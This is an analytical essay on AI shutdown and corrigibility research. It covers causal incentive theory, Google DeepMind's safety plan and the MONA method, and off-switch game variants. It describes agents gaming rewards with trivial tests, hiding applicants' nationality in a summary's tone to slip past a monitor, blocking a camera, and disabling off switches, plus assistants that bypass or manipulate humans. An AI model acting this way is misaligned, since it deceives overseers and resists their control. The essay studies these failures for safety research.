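Both indifference methods assume that the agent's normal pursuit of its reward leaves the human vigilant, an assumption the flattering chatbot violates. Causal indifference is still the better method, because it needs only one obedient policy to exist, whereas utility indifference needs the agent to be able to obey regardless of what it did at its first decision. The difference comes from the copies that ignore requests, which a causally indifferent agent has reason not to build.

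Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives the agent the same kind of uncertain objective as the robot in the off-switch game. Its weakness is that the agent may be wrong about how people respond to it. Suppose the chatbot is trying to help and believes that manipulation reverses every request. It expects 1/2 from respecting and obeying the user, and also 1/2 from manipulating the user and doing the opposite of what they ask, so it will manipulate if doing so has any small added benefit. If the user actually can't be manipulated and asks for what they want, doing the opposite gives −1/2. Respecting and obeying gives 1/2 with either kind of user. Carey and Everitt's counterexample has the same structure, with three possible preferences instead of two.

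Since none of the three methods is reliable without strong assumptions, they propose a fourth, in which the agent maximises any reward function, but only over policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. If at least one such policy exists, the chosen policy is shutdown instructable by definition.

### Does the definition presuppose what people value?

Carey and Everitt themselves raise the main objection to this proposal. Vigilance and caution both refer to *U*, the human's true utility function. A designer who could write down *U* could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility because the programmers might get the goal wrong, so a method that takes the correct goal as an input would not serve their purpose.

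Carey and Everitt reply that designers may be able to secure vigilance and caution, or something close to them, without a full account of human values. To keep people vigilant, one AI system could argue against another's plan, an agent could learn to explain the consequences of its plans, and researchers could use interpretability tools to look for lying. To make an agent cautious, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects. The definition gives these methods a target. They also note that shutdown instructability could help with non-obstruction even if *U* were available.

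This is a good reply for vigilance. The person making the request already has the values in question, so the designer's job is to keep that person informed, which is easier than writing the values down. But the reply doesn't make the fourth method usable as an algorithm, because the method requires the probability of a lapse in vigilance under every policy the agent might adopt. Calculating that probability requires knowing when the person should have asked for shutdown, which depends on *U*.

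Carey and Everitt also worry that vigilance with probability 1 is too strict for existing methods to achieve. The proof above suggests that a near miss may be tolerable. Suppose the agent always obeys, vigilance lapses with probability δ, and no lapse costs the human more than *B* compared with shutdown. The same averaging argument then gives

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]-\delta B$$

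With the original chatbot, a lapse lowers the user's utility by at most 1, so lapses in 5% of conversations can bring the user's expected utility no lower than −0.05. The non-obstruction theorem requires certainty because it allows penalties of any size. Occasional inattention is tolerable with a chatbot that wastes people's time, but for a system that could cause a disaster, *B* is so large that even rare lapses matter. Estimating *B* again requires some knowledge of what people value.

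Caution is harder to secure indirectly. Penalising large effects suits an agent that can stop at any moment without consequences, but Carey and Everitt mention a system running an electricity network, which may be dangerous to switch off directly. They say that such a system should ideally give up its influence and return control "responsibly". They also describe obedience as free of value judgements once the agent understands what shutdown means, but for a system like this that meaning depends partly on human values, because someone has to decide how long a responsible handover may take and which services must keep running in the meantime.

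## Causal incentive concepts in Google DeepMind's safety approach

Carey and Everitt defined what safe shutdown requires, but their method can't run as an algorithm unless someone already knows what people value. Google DeepMind employed several of these theorists, so it is a good place to check whether the causal work changed how a company builds and releases AI systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning systems at least as capable as 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Everitt, Farquhar, Krakovna and Turner were core contributors.

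Google DeepMind's researchers have cited the work on causal incentives and used it to analyse one training method, but the company's current safety policy contains no commitment based on it.

### Corrigibility and shutdown in the 2025 plan

Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against misalignment, which they define as an AI system knowingly causing harm its developers did not intend. First, developers try to train a model to pursue the intended goals, using AI systems to help people judge its work. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring its actions. Shah and colleagues list corrigibility separately, among "safer design patterns" that support these defences but can't ensure safety on their own.

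The plan's definition of corrigibility comes from Soares and colleagues, with the addition that a corrigible system keeps people informed and in control. Shah and colleagues also mention the off-switch game's idea of an agent that is uncertain about its goal. They think corrigibility may not arise by default, because people's changes to an agent might make it less able to achieve its present goal. They cite Stephen Omohundro's informal 2008 argument both for this point and for the claim that training is likely to reinforce habits such as acquiring resources. They don't mention a power-seeking theorem in either passage, although Turner and Krakovna had each co-written one.

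Utility indifference and path-specific objectives change what the agent maximises, but Shah and colleagues write that training an agent to be corrigible "need not require any algorithmic changes". Developers can do it through their choice of data and rewards, for instance by rewarding a system for volunteering information that its user would want. This relies on the hope that a truly corrigible agent is clearly different from one that only appears corrigible, so that the trained behaviour carries over to new situations. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition has a similar aim, but it also specifies when a person must be ready to ask for shutdown, which Shah and colleagues' plan does not.

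The plan treats shutdown as an action operators take. If an automated monitor is confident that a system is behaving very badly, operators could shut the system down and switch to a more trusted one. Shah and colleagues consider this so disruptive that even a very confident alarm should usually lead to an audit instead. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. For example, a self-driving car that is stopped from steering into a wall still needs another path.

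The same passage warns that an agent planning a harmful act has an incentive to make itself indispensable, and suggests regular drills in which a fallback system takes over. Carey and Everitt's caution condition has the same purpose, but the passage doesn't mention it. The drills are still a useful way to check that condition, because they let operators see how people fare without the agent, without anyone having to write down a utility function first.

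Causal influence diagrams, control incentives and path-specific objectives do not appear in the plan's sections on misalignment risk, monitoring, security or safer design. Those sections cover reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that rewards it, through a 2024 experiment. In that experiment, language models that had learned minor ways of gaming their rewards occasionally went on to edit the code that computed those rewards.

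Shah and colleagues' stated priorities help explain these omissions. They think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They acknowledge that other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that those approaches will be ready in time. They see research on the foundations of agency as a longer-term investment.

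### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

One method in the plan does have a causal analysis behind it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. For example, a coding agent might first write tests that are correct but very easy, then write poor code that passes them. An overseer who checked each test for errors would find nothing wrong.

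The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests.
2. The overseer scores how useful that step looks for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's choice using only that score and any immediate reward for the step. Nothing that happens later affects how it rates the step.

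Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action *a*<sub>i</sub> in state *s*<sub>i</sub> to maximise

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

whereas MONA chooses it to maximise

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's approval, which replaces the whole sum over future rewards.

Suppose the overseer gives thorough tests and trivial tests the same reward of 0.1, because all of them are correct. The agent's code then passes 60% of the thorough tests, for a reward of 0.6, or all of the trivial ones, for a reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, ordinary training favours trivial tests because their total reward is 1.1, against 0.7 for thorough ones. Under MONA, only the 0.1 counts towards the choice of tests, so training favours neither kind. The overseer would have to score thorough tests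 higher to get them reliably.

Farquhar and colleagues explain this with the causal concepts from the previous section. Their main theorem is that an ordinary agent choosing an action has an instrumental control incentive on every state and reward from that point to the end of the task. A MONA agent has one on the present state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but on nothing later. The proof uses the graphical criterion that Everitt and colleagues published in 2021. In ordinary training, a path runs from the action through each later state to a reward the agent is maximising. In MONA, later rewards don't count towards the present decision, so there is no such path.

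The criterion shows only that a diagram allows an incentive, so the theorem's claim that agents "have" one is slightly too strong. The safety argument needs only the theorem's other claim, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states. That claim holds for any rewards, provided the diagram is correct.

### Easy tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, each designed to contain a multi-step hack. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back the training algorithm passed those rewards to earlier actions.

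In the coding task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and they trained each method ten times. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a "bad programmer".

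After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. The ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, but the MONA agents did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the loan task, the agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Correct decisions earned +1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA agents averaged roughly 0.4 and ordinary agents averaged more, although a monitor checking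 for references to nationality found almost none in either case.

The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply, but the MONA agents' did not. The agents apparently did not develop this hidden code in response to the monitor. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still concealed it. The researchers suggest that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

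The third task was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees one go in. An agent can push a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole. Because 50 steps subtract only 0.5, this hack always increases the total reward if the agent has time to complete it. Agents that optimised over more steps blocked the camera more often, while the MONA agent, which optimised over one step, did not block it. MONA also trained this behaviour out of an agent that started out always blocking the camera, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

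What the agent learns depends heavily on the source of the approval. In another experiment on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the actual result when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The agent again learned to encode nationality, this time in a form that influenced the fixed copy. In causal terms, the change restored a path from the summary through a later decision to the reward.

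Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds the best policy for a task if the approval equals the true future reward of an optimal agent. But if the reward is faulty, the optimal agent hacks it, and approval equal to that agent's future reward would teach MONA the same hack. The method's safety therefore comes from limiting the agent to plans that a person can see the point of. As a result, the agent will also fail to learn good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant.

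"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" (January 2025) did not recommend training the systems of the time with MONA, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. It presented the method as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't follow.

### Did the method come from the incentive analysis?

The MONA paper suggests that causal incentive analysis was brought in to explain a method that had other origins. It introduces MONA before the causal diagrams, which it then uses to "formalize" an observation about short-sighted agents. Rohin Shah and Farquhar developed the project's initial goals, and David Lindner led the formal results. The acknowledgements thank Everitt for conversations about applying the causal framework to MONA. The paper traces the idea of rewarding approval instead of outcomes to a 2014 essay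 by Paul Christiano, written several years before the first paper on causal incentives.

The connection still goes beyond shared authorship. The theorem *uses* the 2021 criterion in the sense defined earlier, because its proof would fail without it. The training method and the experiments do not depend on the theorem. Farquhar and colleagues also say that the 2021 paper's recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks, can be seen as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

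Path-specific objectives are more closely related to the paper than its brief mention of them suggests. In the 2022 work, Farquhar and colleagues gave reward tampering as an example of influence that designers can't prevent by writing a better reward, because an agent that modifies its reward function may also remove the penalty for doing so. The blocked camera is a simple case of this problem. A path-specific objective could deal with it, but the designer would have to identify the camera as delicate in advance and estimate what it would have shown by default.

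MONA requires neither step, because it cuts every path that runs through a later state. It therefore covers hacks that nobody has thought of, but it also removes the agent's incentive to plan ahead for legitimate purposes, and the overseer has to make up for that. This trade-off is the strongest reason to see MONA as an advance on the earlier work, since estimating default values was one of the main practical obstacles to path-specific objectives.

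### What MONA would do about a shutdown button

The theorem has a consequence for shutdown that the paper doesn't mention. The robot from the earlier example earns 1 per step while it runs, with γ = 0.9. If someone plans to switch it off after the present step, disabling the switch would reduce its reward by 0.5 now and add 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 in discounted reward later, so an ordinary agent would disable the switch. With MONA the later 9 doesn't count, so the robot would disable the switch only if its overseer's approval for doing so were more than 0.5 higher than for leaving the switch alone.

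This removes the incentive to prevent a future shutdown but doesn't solve the rest of the shutdown problem. The robot still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so it could gain by persuading the overseer, within a single step, that the switch is dangerous. It will obey a request to stop only if the overseer rewards stopping. It also has no reason of its own to avoid building a copy that never stops, although it would gain nothing from the copy's later work. Soares and colleagues found the same weakness in utility indifference.

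Farquhar and colleagues discuss shutdown only to explain why other remedies may fail. Designers can fix a faulty agent after the fact only if they can turn it off and replace it, and the paper cites Soares and colleagues for the possibility that future agents will resist this. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA "may be necessary (but not sufficient)" once agents do resist.

The MONA paper also makes clear that the theorem is about what training rewards and doesn't guarantee how the trained agent will behave. A model might stumble on a multi-step hack because its first step happened to look good, or pursue one because of a character that developers gave it by other means. Turner's objection to treating reward as the agent's target applies here too, but it is less serious because MONA needs only the claim that training will not reinforce a step for its distant results, which is easier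 to defend than a claim about what the agent wants.

Shah and colleagues include MONA in their plan under "limited optimization". It is the only approach they single out there as having been tested in frontier AI systems. They describe the method without mentioning causal diagrams, control incentives or the theorem.

### Shutdown in the Frontier Safety Framework

The plan is a research agenda. Google's commitments are in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out the capability levels at which a model could cause serious harm and what the company will do when a model reaches them. The framework's treatment of misalignment has changed with each version.

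| Version | Date | Treatment of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | Mainly concerned with people misusing models |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | A first approach to systems that deliberately undermine human control |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Further protocols, but exploratory levels with no explicit criteria for acceptable risk |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A "tracked" level, with criteria for acceptable risk |

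In announcing version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind (2025) said its initial approach was to detect when models develop a basic capacity for instrumental reasoning (reasoning about the means to an end). In announcing version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had expanded the framework to cover models that "might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) made this expansion the main news. But the misalignment levels in version 3.0 of the framework were "intended for illustration only".

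Version 3.1 commits the company to more, but doesn't mention shutdown, corrigibility or causal incentives. A model reaches the new level when it is good enough at instrumental reasoning to understand its situation and get around basic oversight, so that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". The company will then periodically assess the remaining risk, considering the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Before an external release or a high-risk internal use, the company must judge either that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. A model that blocked its own shutdown would undermine human control, so the framework covers shutdown resistance by implication. However, it doesn't require a test of whether models accept shutdown, of the kind that Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran at the same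 company.

The framework also divides the problem differently from the causal work. Instrumental reasoning is an ability, whereas an instrumental control incentive depends on what the agent is maximising and what it can affect. Google places its level for manipulation under misuse, which concerns a person exploiting a persuasive model rather than a system that manipulates people for its own reward, like Carey and Everitt's chatbot.

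The causal theorems have one indirect link to this policy, through a footnote. Google writes that safeguards against misalignment "may include" limiting what a model can do, monitoring, auditing and alignment training, and the footnote cites the chapter of the 2025 plan that describes MONA and corrigibility. The citation presents both methods as options for Google's safety teams but doesn't commit the company to using either.

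### From shutdown to goals and world models

Shutdown became less prominent in the causal researchers' own work after *Human Control* appeared in 2023. *The Reasons that Agents Act* examined intention, which Carey and Everitt had identified as a missing piece in any direct definition of corrigibility. Members of the group also studied how to measure whether a system is pursuing a goal, and whether an agent that can handle many tasks must have learned a model of its world.

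These questions concern the premises of the earlier theory. Researchers have to establish that a system has a goal, and what it is, before they can use a causal influence diagram to identify an incentive. A trained language model has no labelled utility node. The model also has to represent how its actions affect a shutdown request before it can deliberately exploit that effect. Progress on either question would make the shutdown results easier to apply to real systems, but neither is specifically about shutdown.

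### Weighing the influence

The best evidence that the causal concepts shaped Google DeepMind's approach is the similarity between MONA and path-specific objectives. Both prevent harm by removing the agent's incentive to cause it, even if nobody can detect the harmful behaviour. Farquhar led both projects, and the company's plan presents MONA as a way to prevent failures that oversight misses. A search for only the phrase "control incentive" would miss this similarity.

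But the same idea was available from other sources, including Christiano's essay, and the plan relies mainly on better oversight, broader training, monitoring and computer security, none of which depends on a causal theorem. Later guidance continues in this direction. *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'* (Rowe, 2026) describes a Google roadmap that gives businesses oversight of their AI agents and a way to stop them. Dragan and Popa, who co-wrote the 2025 plan, turned to the safety and security of a single model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

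On balance, the concepts stayed marginal. They precisely explained one optional method, but the company's policy would read the same if nobody had proved the theorems. This is partly because Shah and colleagues chose methods they could apply immediately. A formal account of incentives may become more useful as systems become harder to monitor.

The plan already has a place for such an account. Shah and colleagues list an incentive-based argument among those a developer might one day offer for a system's safety. It would appeal to the training process to show that the system is pursuing the intended goal. A theorem like MONA's could supply part of that argument by showing which outcomes training gives an agent no reason to influence. But Shah and colleagues note that a system can learn an unintended goal that fits its training perfectly and differs from the intended one only in new situations.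 Krakovna and Kramar's power-seeking argument starts from the same possibility, which a diagram of the training rewards cannot rule out.

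## The off-switch game after 2023

The off-switch game, whose idea of an uncertain agent reappears in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, gives a robot a reason to wait for a human's verdict. The 2016 proof relies on several assumptions, and researchers have since dropped them one by one:

1. The human allows the action exactly when it is good for her. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let her make mistakes.
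2. The robot's model of her preferences leaves room for the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied programmers' errors in that model. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)
3. Asking costs nothing. Freedman and Gleave questioned this in a 2022 essay, *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*.
4. The human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side private information.
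5. The robot maximises expected utility, updates its beliefs correctly and receives the human's true verdict. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts all three.
6. There is only one robot. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, added others.

### What researchers already knew by 2018

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already considered a human who makes mistakes in the original paper. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Their model assumes that the human errs mostly when little is at stake, and the robot does not wait for her decision if it is confident enough and she is unreliable enough.

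Wängberg and colleagues offered a general formula. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the action is good, *e*₊ the average utility of good actions, and *r*₊ the chance that the human decides correctly about a good action. Let *p*₋, *e*₋ and *r*₋ be the same quantities for bad actions, so *e*₋ is negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{wait}]=p_+\,r_+\,e_+\;+\;p_-\,(1-r_-)\,e_-$$

The first term comes from good actions the human allows and the second from bad actions she allows by mistake. (The theorem as printed has *r*₋ where its proof has 1 − *r*₋.) In the earlier example, the action was worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the human errs with probability ε whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε and acting at once is worth 2, so the robot should wait if she errs less than 40% of the time.

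The formula allows any belief about the action's value, whereas the 2016 analysis of human error assumed a normal distribution. But it works only if the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good or how bad the action is, so it does not cover every kind of error, although Wängberg and colleagues say it does. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 100, and the human wrongly blocks it only when it is worth 1. Waiting is then worth 50, but the formula gives about 25. The human in the 2016 model errs in this way, so the 2017 theorem allows more beliefs than the 2016 analysis but does not include it as a special case.

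Milli and colleagues argued in the same year, in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, that robots should not always defer to people who behave irrationally. In a 2018 conference paper, Carey found that mistakes in the robot's set of possible reward functions can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. For instance, a robot that wrongly rules out any harm from an action expects to do worse by asking anyone who might veto it by mistake. Carey compared this to the difficulties Soares and colleagues had found, and recommended looking for systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if the prior is wrong.

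Losing utility by asking the human has a similar effect. In the earlier example, waiting gains the robot 4 more than acting if the human never errs, so a robot that had to give up more than 4 to ask would not ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes such losses. If the human is rational and the robot is certain of her preferences, the robot gains nothing by waiting, so any loss from asking makes waiting the worse choice.

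These limits were already known. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions that an agent may ignore a shutdown command if the human is likely to choose badly, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarises Carey's result. A paper published after 2023 therefore needs to do more than find an assumption under which the robot stops waiting for the human's decision.

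### An assistant with private information

Garber and colleagues keep the human perfectly rational and give both players the same payoff, but neither player has to know the full state of the world. The human and the AI assistant each make a private observation. The assistant then acts, switches itself off or waits. If it waits, the human decides whether to let it act or switch it off.

In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code gives both players 0, and running it gives both the following payoff.

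| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

Suppose the assistant always waits. A user on version 1.0 doesn't know which code she would be approving, so she expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and says no. A user on version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and says yes. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

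The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best the pair can do. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have blocked because it might have been modern. So even an assistant that shares a rational human's goals can have an incentive to bypass her.

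In this example, the assistant can solve the problem by telling the user which code it has. She could then approve only compatible code, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. With a limited channel, however, more communication can make the assistant wait less. They construct games in which adding one available message takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

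They also prove a general version of the 2016 result. If the assistant's observation adds nothing about the state to what the human already knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits, because the human can do at least as well deciding alone as the two could by sharing the decision. The original game is a special case, since the human there knows the action's value and the robot has no private information. By the same argument, if the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to wait.

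Carey and Everitt's conditions for guaranteeing shutdown alignment in CIRL include the robot knowing the human's values and observations. The second half of Garber and colleagues' result implies that such a robot has no need to ask her anything. The two results are compatible because shutdown alignment does not require the robot to wait for the human to tell it to shut down.

### When a better-informed human gets asked less

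Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the assistant wait for her less often, even though it can always wait for a human who knows everything it knows. In a variant of the file example, the operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
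| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

First suppose the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the assistant always waits, a user who sees "1" expects a payoff of (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −0.75 and says no, while a user who sees "2" says yes. The average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1, and no other pair of policies does better.

If the user can see the full version number, she still says no on version 1.0, but on version 1.1 she expects (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5 and says yes. If the assistant still asked every time, the average would be (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. By running type A code without asking, it also collects the +1 on version 1.0 and raises the average to 8/6, so it asks only about type B code. The user knows more and both players are better off, but the assistant now asks in half the cases instead of all of them.

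Taking information away from the assistant can also make it wait less. Adding or removing information changes the sets of cases in which the pair can run the code, and reaching the best set may take more waiting or less. These results don't depend on the human treating the assistant's question as a clue to what it knows, since in both file examples she would make the same choices if she ignored that clue. Garber and colleagues also find that when the human ignores such clues, more information can lower the payoff, which could give the assistant an incentive to keep her less informed.

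In these games the assistant bypasses the human only when doing so raises a payoff she shares. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because the payoff may be only the closest available description of what she acts to maximise, leaving out some of what she wants. This is the same worry about misspecified goals that was raised in 2015, and it is a good reason to treat the result as a warning. If the table of payoffs is wrong, an assistant that runs legacy code without asking has removed the check that could have exposed the error. It is not known how often real tasks have this structure, which Garber and colleagues list as an open question.

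Their paper openly generalises the original off-switch game. It cites Wängberg and colleagues, Carey, and Carey and Everitt, but not Milli and colleagues, whose argument concerns irrational humans, or *Agent Incentives*, whose test for the value of information covers a single decision-maker. Neither work would have changed the results. The paper uses a 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya for the value of information to two cooperating players, which fits the problem better. Nayebi later adapted the partially observable game for agents with strictly ranked objectives.

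### Learning the human's verdict and obeying it

In 1967 I. J. Good published a version of the free-information theorem behind Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inequality. It considers an agent that can learn which of several possible pieces of evidence *E* is true before choosing an action *f*:

$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[f\mid E]\;\ge\;\max_f \mathbb{E}[f]$$

The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

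By the graphical test in Everitt and colleagues' *Agent Incentives*, observing a variable before a decision can have value only if the variable is connected to a utility that the decision affects, by a path that the agent's decision and other observations don't block. In the off-switch game, the human's verdict and the robot's utility are connected because both depend on the action's true value. Replacing the human with a coin flip would break that connection. But the test, like Good's theorem, applies to an agent that can still choose freely after observing the variable.

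Neth uses this gap to question the argument for deference. As Neth reconstructs it, the argument has four premises:

1. The robot maximises expected utility.
2. It is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, replacing each probability with the probability given the evidence.
3. Learning is free, so it changes neither the robot's options nor the utilities.
4. By deferring, the robot is certain to learn the human's actual preferences.

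Neth sets the third premise aside, noting only that a robot's proposal might change what the human wants, and argues against the other three.

Neth challenges the first by pointing to decision theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes or allow imprecise probabilities. Agents that follow these theories sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them. Neth challenges the second by citing a proof that exact conditionalisation is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. A sensible agent would also allow for faults in its own updating, and Neth argues that any such doubt, however small, makes it rational to reject free information in some situation.

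These two objections weaken the 2016 theorem less than Neth suggests. If the human is rational and informed, waiting is never worse and sometimes better, so any decision theory that favours such an option will recommend it. The robot also doesn't have to update on anything, because the human makes the final choice. The objections matter only if her verdict may be wrong, or if the robot decides for itself after hearing it. Even then, a cautious robot need not bypass her. A robot that considered only the worst case would switch itself off, because a human who errs might approve a harmful action.

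The objection to the fourth premise is much stronger. In Neth's example, adapted from Stuart Russell, an AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. There is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel, and it is worth 45 on average if she does, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right. Asking gains only 0.5 because Rob is already so confident that she would like it.

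Now suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Asking and then doing as she says is worth

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45-0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5=40.5-41\varepsilon$$

which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2%. Past that point, Rob does better to book without asking.

This is consistent with Good's theorem. At an error rate of 2%, obeying Alice is worth 39.68, but hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. The theorem supports listening to Alice, but not obeying her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues came close to this distinction in their conclusion, warning that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

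Wängberg and colleagues' 2017 formula already gives the result of Neth's example. With *p*₊ = 0.9, *e*₊ = 45, *e*₋ = −5 and an error rate of ε, it yields exactly 40.5 − 41ε. Neth calculates from first principles and cites Milli and colleagues and Carey but not Wängberg and colleagues, so this part of the paper is a rederivation. Neth also presents perfect access to human preferences as an assumption of the 2016 paper without mentioning that paper's section on human error. Neth does add a separation of learning from deferring, because the 2017 formula gives the value of obeying the human but not of listening to her and then choosing.

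### How much depends on the prior

Neth accepts that Rob's decision to book looks acceptable if its prior is reasonable, since a veto from Alice is probably a mistake. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. If Rob were surer still, with a belief spread evenly from −1 to 99, it would stop asking at an error rate of about 0.01%.

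Carey had reached a similar conclusion about bad priors, and Neth cites that work in a footnote on misspecified models. The two arguments differ in how bad the prior has to be. When Alice's answers are perfectly reliable, Rob strictly prefers to ask as long as it assigns some probability to her disliking the hotel. When her answers are unreliable, Rob can assign some probability to that and still be too confident to ask.

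Neth then considers a higher-stakes example, also from Russell, in which a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. A single refusal to defer could then have irreversible effects. But the same formula suggests that high stakes can also make a robot more willing to wait. If Rob believed that a hotel Alice disliked would leave her worse off by 200 on average instead of 5, asking would beat booking at any error rate below 33%. The danger is a robot that underestimates the harm. Human error also matters less if people are more careful with important decisions, as they are in the 2016 model. Neth instead uses the same error rate for the hotel and the sky.

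Neth draws a broader dilemma from this. A proof that AI agents will defer can use strong assumptions, which real agents may not meet, or weak ones, which may not be enough to prove anything useful. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "provably beneficial AI", which Russell has used for the goal of this research. It is a weaker objection to giving agents some uncertainty about human preferences, because that uncertainty still widens the range of error rates at which they wait.

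### More than one agent

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether agents that would wait when alone would also wait when together. In their opening example, two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. The table gives one system's payoff for each combination of choices.

| | Other system is off | Other system waits | Other system acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Act | 4 | 4 | 3 |

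On its own, the system prefers to wait, by 5 to 4. If it expects its rival to act, it prefers to act too, by 3 to 2. Both waiting and both acting are therefore Nash equilibria: neither system gains by changing its choice if the other doesn't. When both act, each country gets 3 instead of the 6 it gets when both wait.

This example departs from the off-switch game because the systems have rival goals. The main theorems restore a shared payoff and use the noisy human from 2016, whose choices become more random as a parameter β increases. For one agent whose belief about the action's value is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal and colleagues prove that it waits exactly when

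$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This sharpens the original paper's condition, which left an average over the human's behaviour to be calculated.

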